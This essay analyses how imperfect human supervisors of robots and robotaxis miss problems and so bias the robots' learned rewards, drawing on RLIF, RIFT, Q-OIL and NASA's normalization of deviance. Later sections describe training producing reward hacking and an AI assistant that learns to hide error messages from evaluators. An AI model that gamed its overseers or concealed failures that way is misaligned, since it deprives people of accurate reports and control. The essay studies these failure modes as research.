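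Vay's remote drivers control the car continuously, so they know how each situation developed. An operator called in to help a car first has to understand the scene, often under time pressure. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and prompted a remote agent in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, the agent answered no, and the car drove past, without a crash, while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The agent's distance may not explain the mistake, since five other vehicles also passed the bus.

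### When the intervention is the error

Two of Tesla's robotaxis crashed in Austin while remote operators were driving them. In July 2025 a car stopped at the side of a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor aboard asked for help. The operator took control, accelerated, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over the stationary car, drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

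Neither car had passengers, and the damage was minor. But both cars were standing still when the operators took over, so the interventions caused the collisions. Tesla's accounts, which Alvarez (2026) reproduces in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, don't explain what the operators could see or how long the delay was, or mention any attempt by the monitors to stop the operators.

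An algorithm such as HG-DAgger, which copies the human's actions after a takeover, would learn from the July crash to drive into a fence. RLIF would penalise the step just before the takeover, when the car was safely parked.

Tesla has since reported more of these crashes. In May 2026 a remote operator in Houston was helping a car out of a dead-end road when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analysis published under a pen name, counts five crashes with a remote driver among Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself.

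Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That was inevitable, because a successful rescue produces no crash report. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators take over, so the five crashes might come from 50 takeovers or 50,000. Senator Markey's office asked seven automated-vehicle companies, including Tesla and Waymo, how often people intervene remotely, and Axios reports that none of them disclosed it. Motorhead notes that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote driver. But Waymo's remote agents advise the car instead of driving it, so this doesn't show that they are more skilled than Tesla's operators.

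The *Q-OIL* experiment gives a better idea of how often interventions are mistakes, though in a simulation. Participants familiar with teleoperation watched the robot arm through two camera views and could take over with a hand controller. They controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers scored actions using a reference policy they had trained separately.

The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. By the reference estimate, the robot needed on average about three times as many steps to finish after a person's correction as after the best available action. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal.

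These scores may be too harsh. *Q-OIL* notes that each task allows several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A person who started a different solution from the reference policy's could score badly without making a mistake.

The researchers did not have anyone review the moments when participants let the robot continue, so the experiment can't provide a catch rate. It does allow an estimate of how much a lack of intervention reveals about stalling, which tended to prompt interventions. The researchers built a rule that predicts an intervention whenever recent progress falls below a threshold, and tested it on data they had set aside. People intervened at 17.5% of the moments the rule flagged, compared with about 8.4% of all moments, and the rule flagged 60.6% of all interventions.

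These figures imply that the rule flagged about 29% of moments as stalling and that people intervened at about 5% of the unflagged moments. By Bayes' theorem, the robot was stalling, as the rule defines it, at 26% of the moments when nobody stepped in, only slightly less than the 29% for all moments.

Looking at single moments understates how often people respond to a stall, because a person may intervene a few steps after it begins. Some of the stalls were probably too brief to need correcting. Even so, people usually did nothing when the robot stalled. These data also give little support to algorithms that treat a lack of intervention at a particular step as a sign of a better action, since the robot's actions scored about as well at takeovers as at other times.

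Each participant watched one robot that was still learning and often failed. They had no reason to look away, unlike someone with four other robots to supervise.

### How many robots one person can handle

Researchers who study people working with robots call the time a robot can work without attention before its performance drops too far its *neglect time*. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with the robot when it needs her. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used these two quantities to estimate *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can handle:

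fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If each robot can work unattended for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, an operator can handle five, because four can work while she attends to the fifth.

Experiments suggest that the benefit of adding robots levels off at different points. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search task, and the gains diminished after about eight robots. The paper also reports that some tasks seem to have no such plateau. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once through 20 cluttered scenes. This took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with up to 100 minutes for one robot at a time, but planning took slightly longer and the success rate was lower.

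A robot that stops and waits for help can safely go unattended for a while, unlike one that is crossing a cycle lane. Fan-out doesn't capture this difference because it is based on neglect time, which measures how long a robot keeps working well, and a hazard may arise and pass within that time.

### Five robots in turn

Suppose that the delivery robot's supervisor now has five robots and watches each for 10 seconds in turn. Each robot is then watched for 10 seconds in every 50. If a hazard is visible for 4 seconds, the supervisor is watching for at least part of that time if the hazard begins during those 10 seconds or up to 4 seconds before them. That is 14 seconds out of 50, or 28% of the time.

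She also needs time to act. If she notices every problem she sees and takes exactly 2.3 seconds to stop the robot, hazards that begin too early will end before she can react, and the 14 seconds shrink to 11.7. If she also needs 3 seconds to understand each scene when she switches to it, only 8.7 seconds remain.

| Robots | Hazard overlaps a look | Stopped in time | Stopped in time, with 3 seconds to understand the scene |
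|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 59% | 44% |
| 5 | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 14% | 12% | 9% |

Shorter looks would help a supervisor only if she understood each scene quickly. If she spent 2 seconds at a time on each of five robots, she would be watching the right robot during at least part of 60% of hazards, but if she needed 3 seconds to understand a scene, she would always move on too soon.

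Adding robots makes the log longer without making it much more informative. Suppose the five robots run the same policy and make 5,000 manoeuvres in the time one robot makes 1,000, and she stops none of them. With a catch rate of 17%, the 95% upper bound on the problem rate, 3/(nd), is about 0.34%. If she had watched one robot continuously and caught every problem, the bound would be 0.3%. An engineer who forgot that the supervisor was dividing her attention would calculate 0.06% from the longer log, which is nearly six times too low.

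Few supervisors would follow such a rigid rota, and a good one would spend more time on whichever robot was in the most difficult place. But Swamy, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) that people lose the ability to decide which robot needs them most as the number of robots grows. Their program learns a person's preferences from her choices among a few robots, then uses them to pick which robot in a larger fleet she should control. The program's picks depend on those choices, so if she tends to overlook robots that pass too close to pushchairs when she has three to watch, it has little basis for sending her to them when she has 30.

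### Waiting for the robot to ask

Some operators don't watch the robots and instead wait for alerts. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be with ten robots by multiplying the share of time that one robot needed intervention by ten. By this estimate, the operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These averages come from running one robot at a time, and the paper cautions that they don't put an upper limit on how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits. At 30.8%, if alerts came at random, the operator would already be busy with another robot when roughly one in four arrived.

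The estimate counts the time spent intervening but not the time spent watching to see whether an intervention is needed. That makes sense only if the robots reliably detect their own problems. If they don't, a low workload may mean that most problems never reach the operator.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios, or one for every 43 cars. An agent can't watch 43 cars closely, and in the school-bus case the car stopped and contacted an agent. When a Waymo car completes a trip without an agent's help, its record mainly shows that the car didn't contact one, which it would have had no reason to do if it had mistaken a school bus for a parked coach.

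## How missed problems become wrong labels and inflated values

If a learning program trained on a trip in which a robotaxi mistook a school bus for a parked coach, it would probably count the trip as good. The same thing happens on a smaller scale each time the delivery robot's supervisor misses a problem.

### Labels that are wrong mostly in one direction

Suppose an engineer marks every stopped manoeuvre in the delivery robot's log as bad and every other manoeuvre as acceptable. Of the 1,000 labels, 18 are wrong, because eight missed problems are marked acceptable and ten good manoeuvres are marked bad. Such errors are called *label noise*. They affect 40% of the problems but only 1% of the acceptable manoeuvres. Reviewing the 22 stops would correct the labels on the ten good manoeuvres, but the eight remaining errors would all make the robot look better than it is.

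*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which some cases are labelled positive and the rest may be positive or negative. Medical records are one example, because they list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, so a record that doesn't mention diabetes may still belong to someone who has it. The 12 justified stops in the robot's log are like the diagnosed patients.

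The simplest assumption is that the supervisor has the same chance, d, of catching each problem. The chance that a manoeuvre gets a "bad" label is then d times the chance that it is a problem. As Bekker and Davis explain, a program trained on these labels still ranks manoeuvres correctly from safest to most dangerous, and dividing its estimates by d gives the true probabilities.

Without that division, the program can be badly wrong about individual situations. If the robot goes wrong 80% of the time at a blind corner and the supervisor catches 60% of its problems, only 48% of the manoeuvres there get a "bad" label. A program that picks the more common label would therefore classify the corner as safe. If she caught fewer than half of the problems, it would classify every situation as safe, even one where the robot always goes wrong.

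### A penalty that is too small

RLIF, the method that gives a reward of −1 to the step before an intervention and 0 to every other step, turns these missing labels into missing penalties. A problem ought to earn −1, but it does so only if the supervisor intervenes, which happens with probability d. Its average reward is therefore

d × (−1) + (1 − d) × 0 = −d.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* reaches the same result and writes it as −(1 − p_fn), where p_fn is the chance of missing a problem.

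The delivery robot's supervisor misses some problems and makes some needless stops, so a problem receives an average penalty of 0.6 instead of 1, and an acceptable manoeuvre receives 0.01 instead of 0. The average penalty per manoeuvre over the whole log is 0.022, close to the correct 0.020, because her ten needless stops roughly offset the eight she should have made but didn't. But the robot learns by comparing behaviours, and the difference between the average penalties for a problem and an acceptable manoeuvre has shrunk from 1 to 0.59. An engineer who checked only the overall average would not notice this.

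When the supervisor misses a problem, the robot receives no penalty for it, so the robot's learned values become too high in situations that tend to lead to problems. The effect on the robot's choices depends on whether the supervisor misses all kinds of problem equally often.

### When every problem is equally easy to miss

If the catch rate is the same for every behaviour and there are no needless stops, all penalties shrink by the same factor. An action with twice the problem rate of another still gets twice the penalty, so the actions keep the same ranking. A robot whose only reward comes from interventions would choose the same policy, but would need more data to learn it because penalties would be rarer.

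Most robots have other goals, such as finishing deliveries quickly, and the rewards for those goals don't shrink when the supervisor misses problems. Consider a shortcut that earns a bonus of 0.06 for the time it saves and causes a problem 10% of the time. Its true worth is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the robot should take the ordinary route, which is worth 0. If the supervisor catches only 50% of problems, the shortcut seems to be worth 0.06 − 0.05 = +0.01, and the robot takes it.

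| Catch rate | Apparent worth of the shortcut | Highest problem rate at which the bonus seems worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.04 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.00 | 10% |
| 50% | +0.01 | 12% |
| 20% | +0.04 | 30% |

The last column is the bonus divided by the catch rate. With a catch rate of 20%, the robot accepts five times as much risk as its designers intended for the same bonus. The designers could compensate by making the penalty larger, but only if they knew the catch rate and it stayed the same. A robot that learned to avoid the shortcut while its supervisor caught 80% of problems might start using it again once she came to trust the robot and caught only half.

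### When some problems are easier to miss than others

Suppose the delivery robot can take one of two routes. On the first, it sometimes gets stuck behind parked vans, and its supervisor usually notices. On the second, it sometimes passes too close to pushchairs, and she usually doesn't notice.

| Route | Problem rate | Catch rate | True penalty | Average penalty in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
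| Parked vans | 5% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pushchairs | 10% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The route with pushchairs has twice as many problems but a smaller penalty, so the robot learns to prefer it even if it has no other rewards. Scaling up both penalties by the same factor doesn't help. If the robot uses both routes equally, the overall catch rate is 50%, and dividing both penalties by 0.5 gives 0.06 for the pushchair route and 0.09 for the other, which is still the wrong order. More data would only make the robot more certain of the wrong ranking. In general, the more dangerous behaviour looks safer whenever its catch rate is lower by a larger factor than its problem rate is higher. Here the pushchair route has a third of the other route's catch rate and twice its problem rate.

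This can't be detected from the log. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labels may be missing because the condition is rare or because people seldom detect it. If the catch rate can vary without limit from case to case, no method can tell which explanation is right. They consider it unrealistic to assume the same catch rate for every case in most real data. Whether a patient has been diagnosed, for instance, depends on how severe her symptoms are and on her social and economic circumstances.

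The ranking can stay correct despite unequal catch rates if the robot's supervisor catches a larger share of problems in behaviours that go wrong more often. Bekker and Davis describe cases in which the clearest examples are most likely to get a label, as when people with more symptoms are easier to diagnose. They prove that the order is preserved if the chance of a label rises with the chance that the case is a true one.

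The low-prevalence effect works in this direction, since people catch a larger share of common problems than of rare ones. By itself, it would exaggerate the difference between a risky behaviour and a safer one without reversing their order. The order reverses in the table because getting stuck is easier to see than passing too close, regardless of which happens more often.

Experiments with people suggest that such differences are common. Participants in *Q-OIL*, for example, reacted mainly to lack of progress. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that people's decisions to correct a robot depended on how it had just been moving. Participants seemed to pay attention to cues such as whether the robot was moving efficiently, and often waited until the end of the task to intervene. A robot that moves smoothly and efficiently towards a mistake may therefore get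 less correction than one that hesitates.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

A missed problem also affects the learned values of the steps that led to it. Reinforcement learning programs usually estimate a step's value partly from the estimated value of the next one, as PVP4Real does. This method, called *bootstrapping*, lets a robot learn that a harmless-looking action is bad because of what comes later, but it also passes any error in the later estimate back to earlier steps.

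Suppose the delivery robot turns into an alley, drives to the far end, and has to pull out across a busy cycle lane, which is always a problem. The supervisor catches the problem 60% of the time, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and there are no other rewards.

| Step | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls out across the cycle lane | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| Drives to the far end | −0.90 | −0.54 |
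| Turns into the alley | −0.81 | −0.49 |

Every value in the chain is 40% too close to zero. The robot should take a detour around the alley if the penalty for lost time is 0.60. But the learned penalty for entering the alley is only 0.49, so the robot turns in. An engineer reviewing footage of the turn would find nothing wrong, because turning into an alley is harmless and the label is correct. The error in the turn's learned value comes from an event two steps later that nobody stopped.

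*Q-OIL* describes the same mechanism with the sign reversed. Its method gives the robot a bonus for the human's actions during an intervention, to encourage the robot to explore them. A single learned value would pass the bonus back to the steps before the intervention, so the robot would learn to value the mistakes that made a person step in. The method prevents this by learning two values. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other includes only the task reward and is used to estimate future reward, so the bonus does not pass back to earlier steps.

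This solution doesn't work for missed problems. The researchers can separate out the bonus because they added it, but no one knows which penalties are missing from a log. Genuine penalties also have to carry back to earlier steps, or the robot would never learn to avoid the alley.

A missed problem can matter even more if the program treats a supervisor's stop as the end of all reward. A stopped robot then loses everything it would have earned afterwards, on top of the penalty of 1 for the intervention, while a robot whose problem is missed loses none of this. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* removed the intervention penalty and found that a simulated lander still learned to avoid being stopped, but its success rate at landing collapsed. The paper recommends treating a stop as a break in the recording, so that the value of the next situation still counts.

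### Why training favours faults that are hard to see

A learning robot repeats whatever behaviour has the highest estimated value. That estimate can be high because the behaviour rarely causes problems or because the supervisor rarely catches them, so training favours both kinds of behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot knows ten ways to cross a square. Five have a problem rate of 2% and five have a problem rate of 10%. Some problems are easier to see than others, so within each group the supervisor catches 10% of the problems with one way of crossing, and 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with the other four. Before training, the robot uses all ten ways equally often. After training, it uses only the one with the smallest penalty, which has a problem rate of 2% and a catch rate of 10%.

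| Per 1,000 crossings | Problems | Stops | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| After training | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Training has made the robot three times safer, but it looks 15 times safer if judged by the number of stops. The supervisor is as attentive as before, but her catch rate has fallen because the robot now makes only the kind of mistake that she rarely notices. Anyone who measured her catch rate before training and used it afterwards would estimate 4 problems per 1,000 crossings when the true figure is 20.

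Choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates favours the ones that happen to be too high. More data would correct random errors, but missing penalties push every estimate upwards, so a behaviour whose faults nobody sees keeps its high estimate however often the robot repeats it.

The Road Runner agent that Saunders and colleagues trained is a real example of this: it found a way of dying that the automated Blocker overlooked. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* provides another example, with people supervising a car on a simulated motorway, where EIL failed in every run. EIL produced the fastest car of the five methods tested, but the car travelled only about 130 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. The supervisors both missed problems and intervened late, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

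### The set of policies that nobody stops

Even a supervisor who never misses a problem may not give a robot enough information to learn its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* explains why by looking at all the policies the robot could follow.

Each policy determines the share of time the robot spends on each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. These shares can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If the robot can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The intervention rate is a weighted average of the shares, so the policies with the fewest interventions lie on one face of the polytope, which may be a single corner.

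If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot's action differs from the best one, this face is a single point, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task perfectly. If she steps in only to prevent one particular bad action, the face contains a huge number of policies, including useless ones. The paper measures how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. It also proves that, if the face contains more than one point, no rule for picking a policy from it is best for every task.

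Suppose the supervisor makes no needless stops and some policy causes no problems at all. If she catches every kind of problem at least some of the time, only a policy without problems can avoid interventions entirely, so her misses don't change which policies the robot prefers. If she never catches one kind of problem, policies that cause only that kind also avoid interventions entirely, and the robot has no reason to prefer policies without problems.

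The researchers illustrate this with Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a landing area. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped any run in which the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the ground, so it was never stopped, but it didn't complete the task. In another simulation, a two-legged runner trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

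Their own method, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT), starts from a policy that has already learned something about the task, usually by copying demonstrations. Like RLIF, RIFT penalises interventions, but it also penalises the robot for moving away from this starting policy, with a weight ω. Among policies that avoid interventions, it therefore tends to choose one close to the demonstrations, whereas RLIF favours the one that keeps the robot's choices most varied. Under the same supervisor, RIFT learned to land.

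RIFT's weakness is that it depends on the starting policy. When the researchers started with a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded nearly 50% of the time, RIFT barely changed the policy's performance.

### Simulated delays and misses

The researchers then tested both methods with supervisors who reacted late. Normally, the simulated supervisor stopped a run as soon as the lander's action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. In this test, it stopped the run a fixed number of steps later, or on the last step if the run ended first. The table shows how often the lander succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals.

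| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |

RLIF failed almost completely at delays of 32 steps or more. Its results at shorter delays go up and down, and the intervals are too wide to show a steady decline. RLIF learns only from the misplaced penalties, whereas RIFT could fall back on its starting policy.

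In a further test, the supervisor had a fixed probability of failing to react at each step where she should have intervened. The last column shows how likely she would be to miss a ten-step problem entirely.

| Chance of a miss at each step | RLIF | RIFT | Chance of missing a ten-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.58 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 80% | 0.31 ± 0.18 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 11% |
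| 90% | 0.45 ± 0.24 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 90% |

RLIF's success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.20 when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps, and the intervals for the two rates don't overlap. The results in between are too noisy to show where the decline begins. The decline probably happens because RLIF also rewards varied behaviour, and that reward has more influence when the penalties shrink. The paper proves that giving variety too much weight can increase the intervention rate.

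RIFT's success rate fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. Dividing the intervention penalty by 100 has much the same effect as multiplying ω by 100, and in a separate test RIFT worked nearly as well as possible over a 10- to 100-fold range of ω. Needless stops did more damage. When 99% of successful runs would have included one, RIFT's success rate dropped to 0.61, about the same as RLIF's, because each stop prevented the robot from learning what would have come next.

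These results are encouraging for supervisors whose misses resemble the simulated ones, but the simulated misses were independent of one another and of what the robot was doing. Real supervisors tend to miss several steps in a row. A supervisor who is reading a message misses all ten steps of a ten-step problem, whereas a simulated supervisor who misses 80% of steps notices at least one of the ten 89% of the time. The simulation also made every fault equally hard to see, so its misses shrank all the penalties by the same factor and could not reverse a ranking like that of the two delivery routes.

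An experiment in the same paper is closer to that case. Some of its simulated supervisors reacted only to the lander's horizontal behaviour, so they caught effectively none of the faulty descents. When RIFT failed under these supervisors, it failed because the lander crashed into the ground.

The paper also proves that RIFT's best policy never has a higher intervention rate than the starting policy. Its problem rate can still be higher. If the delivery robot started on the route with parked vans and moved to the one with pushchairs, its intervention rate would fall from 4.5% to 3% while its problem rate doubled.

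The RIFT researchers didn't test their method with human supervisors, and they list this as a limitation. *Q-OIL* ranked six learning methods by how well they worked with real people, and then with three kinds of simulated supervisor. One kind reacted to stalled progress and had been tuned on data from people, and its ranking matched the real one exactly. Another kind judged each action by its quality, as the default supervisor in the Lunar Lander experiments did, and its ranking matched less well. RIFT's advantage over RLIF may therefore be larger or smaller with people.

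### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Supervisors can also approve of bad behaviour because the evidence of it never reaches them, however closely they watch. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two records of an AI system's behaviour and a program learns a reward from their choices. In the paper's mathematical model, the evaluators respond to every comparison, so inattention plays no part.

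Each evaluator sees only some of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. She tends to choose the record that she expects to have the higher total reward, given that belief. A program that assumes she saw everything will learn how good each behaviour looks to her instead of how good it is. Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of a run as

max(0, apparent reward − true reward),

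and the *underestimation error* as the same thing with the two rewards swapped.

They prove a result about what training then produces, assuming that a given course of events always looks the same to the evaluator. If a policy looks best but isn't, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. One is *deceptive inflation*, where it looks better than the truly best policy and evaluators overestimate it more. The other is *overjustification*, where evaluators underestimate it less but it does worse at the task.

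In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log of its messages. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. If she isn't suspicious enough, hiding errors earns the best rating on average, and training teaches the assistant to do it. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training on the ratings is enough to produce the behaviour.

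Overjustification happens when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation produces no message by default. If the evaluator assumes that an empty log means the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to print long reports that she would rather not read. A supervisor who makes needless stops might similarly teach the delivery robot to crawl past every puddle because she once found a swerve alarming.

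The mathematics applies to live supervision only by analogy, since someone with a stop button doesn't compare pairs of records. But it supports the argument about faults that are hard to see, and it shows that even a perfectly attentive supervisor wouldn't be enough to prevent the drift. If the delivery robot's cameras don't show its rear wheels, nothing in training discourages it from clipping people's heels. The model also contains an exception, which Lang and colleagues regard as unrealistic. An evaluator's ratings would be right on average, even if she saw nothing, if she knew exactly which policy the system was following and how its surroundings worked, and reasoned perfectly.

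A program could try to account for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their installation examples, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs the program knew exactly. A program that ignored the evaluator's limited view chose the wrong behaviour in all four. One that accounted for it chose correctly in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining version, two different sets of goals would have produced the same ratings, so no amount of feedback could distinguish them.

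*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory and identifies conditions under which this ambiguity disappears. Roughly, the evaluator's beliefs about everything she might see have to cover every combination of relevant features that can occur. The paper acknowledges that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely, or even list the features they care about. For the delivery robot, an engineer would need to know what the supervisor assumes about the pavement behind the robot whenever the view ahead looks clear.

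## How risky behaviour comes to look acceptable when it goes uncorrected

When a supervisor misses problems, the robot's learned values become too high. Her idea of what counts as a problem can also shift, until she expects behaviour that she would once have stopped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process *normalization of deviance*. People gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed from it yet. Vaughan developed the idea to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the decision to launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct.

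### Burnt seals

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The primary ring had to hold back hot gas, and the secondary ring was its backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although the design required it to close. A 1979 memo from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the design.

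After most flights, engineers recovered the boosters and inspected the rings.

| Flight | What the inspection found | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings | "Not a constraint to future launches" |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past primary rings in both boosters, and heat had reached a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
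| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had eroded too | Formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for every later flight |

The 1984 decision relied on Thiokol's calculation that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage still sealed. The difference, about 5%, served as a safety margin. A year later a ring lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said the limit applied only to rings that sealed, and this one never had. When a member of the Commission suggested that his criteria for flight had loosened as the damage got worse, Mulloy agreed.

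Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how engineers could do this in good faith. A first decision that meets with "success or no obvious failure" sets a precedent for the next one. A flight with erosion was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The worst damage seemed to come from freak conditions, such as the record cold before the January 1985 launch. Once erosion was common, engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

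Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He also compared the launches to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

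Vaughan rejected the comparison to Russian roulette. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as finding that engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people it was safe to fly, whereas someone playing Russian roulette knows the danger. The two views are compatible, because Feynman was describing what the flights proved and Vaughan was describing what the engineers believed.

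Some uneventful flights provided useful evidence. On the night before the launch, managers looked for a link between temperature and ring damage by comparing only the flights that had damage, and found no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had heat damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at 31°F. The undamaged flights were informative because someone had inspected the rings, whereas a safe return alone would have shown only that any damage had not been catastrophic.

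### Foam on the fuel tank

Insulating foam covered the space shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements banned the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. Debris struck the shuttle on its first flight in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam kept falling on later flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that with each successful landing, engineers and managers increasingly regarded foam loss as inevitable and as a maintenance issue. They came to classify it as "in-family", meaning within the range of problems they had already seen and believed they understood.

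The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the range of deviations that NASA accepted to an elastic waistband, which expanded to hold larger ones. NASA treated damage that did not destroy a shuttle as evidence in favour of the next flight.

In October 2002 a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke off a ramp on the left side of a space shuttle's fuel tank and struck one of the boosters. Managers had treated every earlier loss they knew of from this ramp as an anomaly to resolve before the next launch. This time they only asked for a report, and postponed its due date until after the next two flights. The argument in a briefing for the first of those flights was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Columbia made the second flight, in January 2003. Foam from the same ramp hit its left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven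 people aboard.

NASA's safety office had estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not lose foam on the next flight. Among other errors, the calculation did not account for flights without usable images of the ramp. The Board found foam loss on seven of the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%. Two of the seven had gone unnoticed until the Board asked NASA to look again. Assuming that a flight without usable images lost no foam is the same mistake as assuming that a manoeuvre was acceptable because nobody stopped it.

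NASA also had a lucky escape in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed its skin to the heat of re-entry. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander told the Board that the heat might otherwise have burned through. When foam hit Columbia 14 years later, managers declined to have the crew inspect the damage.

### How people judge a lucky escape

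The Atlantis flight was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes.

Their first study asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. They were judging the decisions by their results, so they gave the manager credit for avoiding failure by luck.

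A second set of experiments examined what people did next. In one, two groups read the same data on the chance of failure, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses lowered the risk people felt without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choice would have been reasonable if people had concluded that failure was less likely than the data suggested.

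*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports, from studies involving hurricanes and oil drilling, that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The delivery robot's log encourages the first view, because it records a pass that missed a cyclist by a hand's width the same way as one that left plenty of room.

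These short experiments used described scenarios, so they show that a single piece of news can make people bolder, but not how far people will drift over years.

### A robot that leaves less room

Suppose the delivery robot passes one cyclist on every trip. Each time it shortens the gap by 20 cm, it gains 0.01 in reward for the time saved and its chance of a crash quadruples. A crash subtracts 40 from its reward. The supervisor allows every pass, and the robot makes 500 trips at each distance. These figures are invented. The last column shows what the robot would learn if no crash occurred.

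| Gap | Crash risk per trip | Chance of 500 trips without a crash | True worth per trip | Learned worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 1 in 32,000 | 98% | −0.001 | 0 |
| 80 cm | 1 in 8,000 | 94% | +0.005 | +0.01 |
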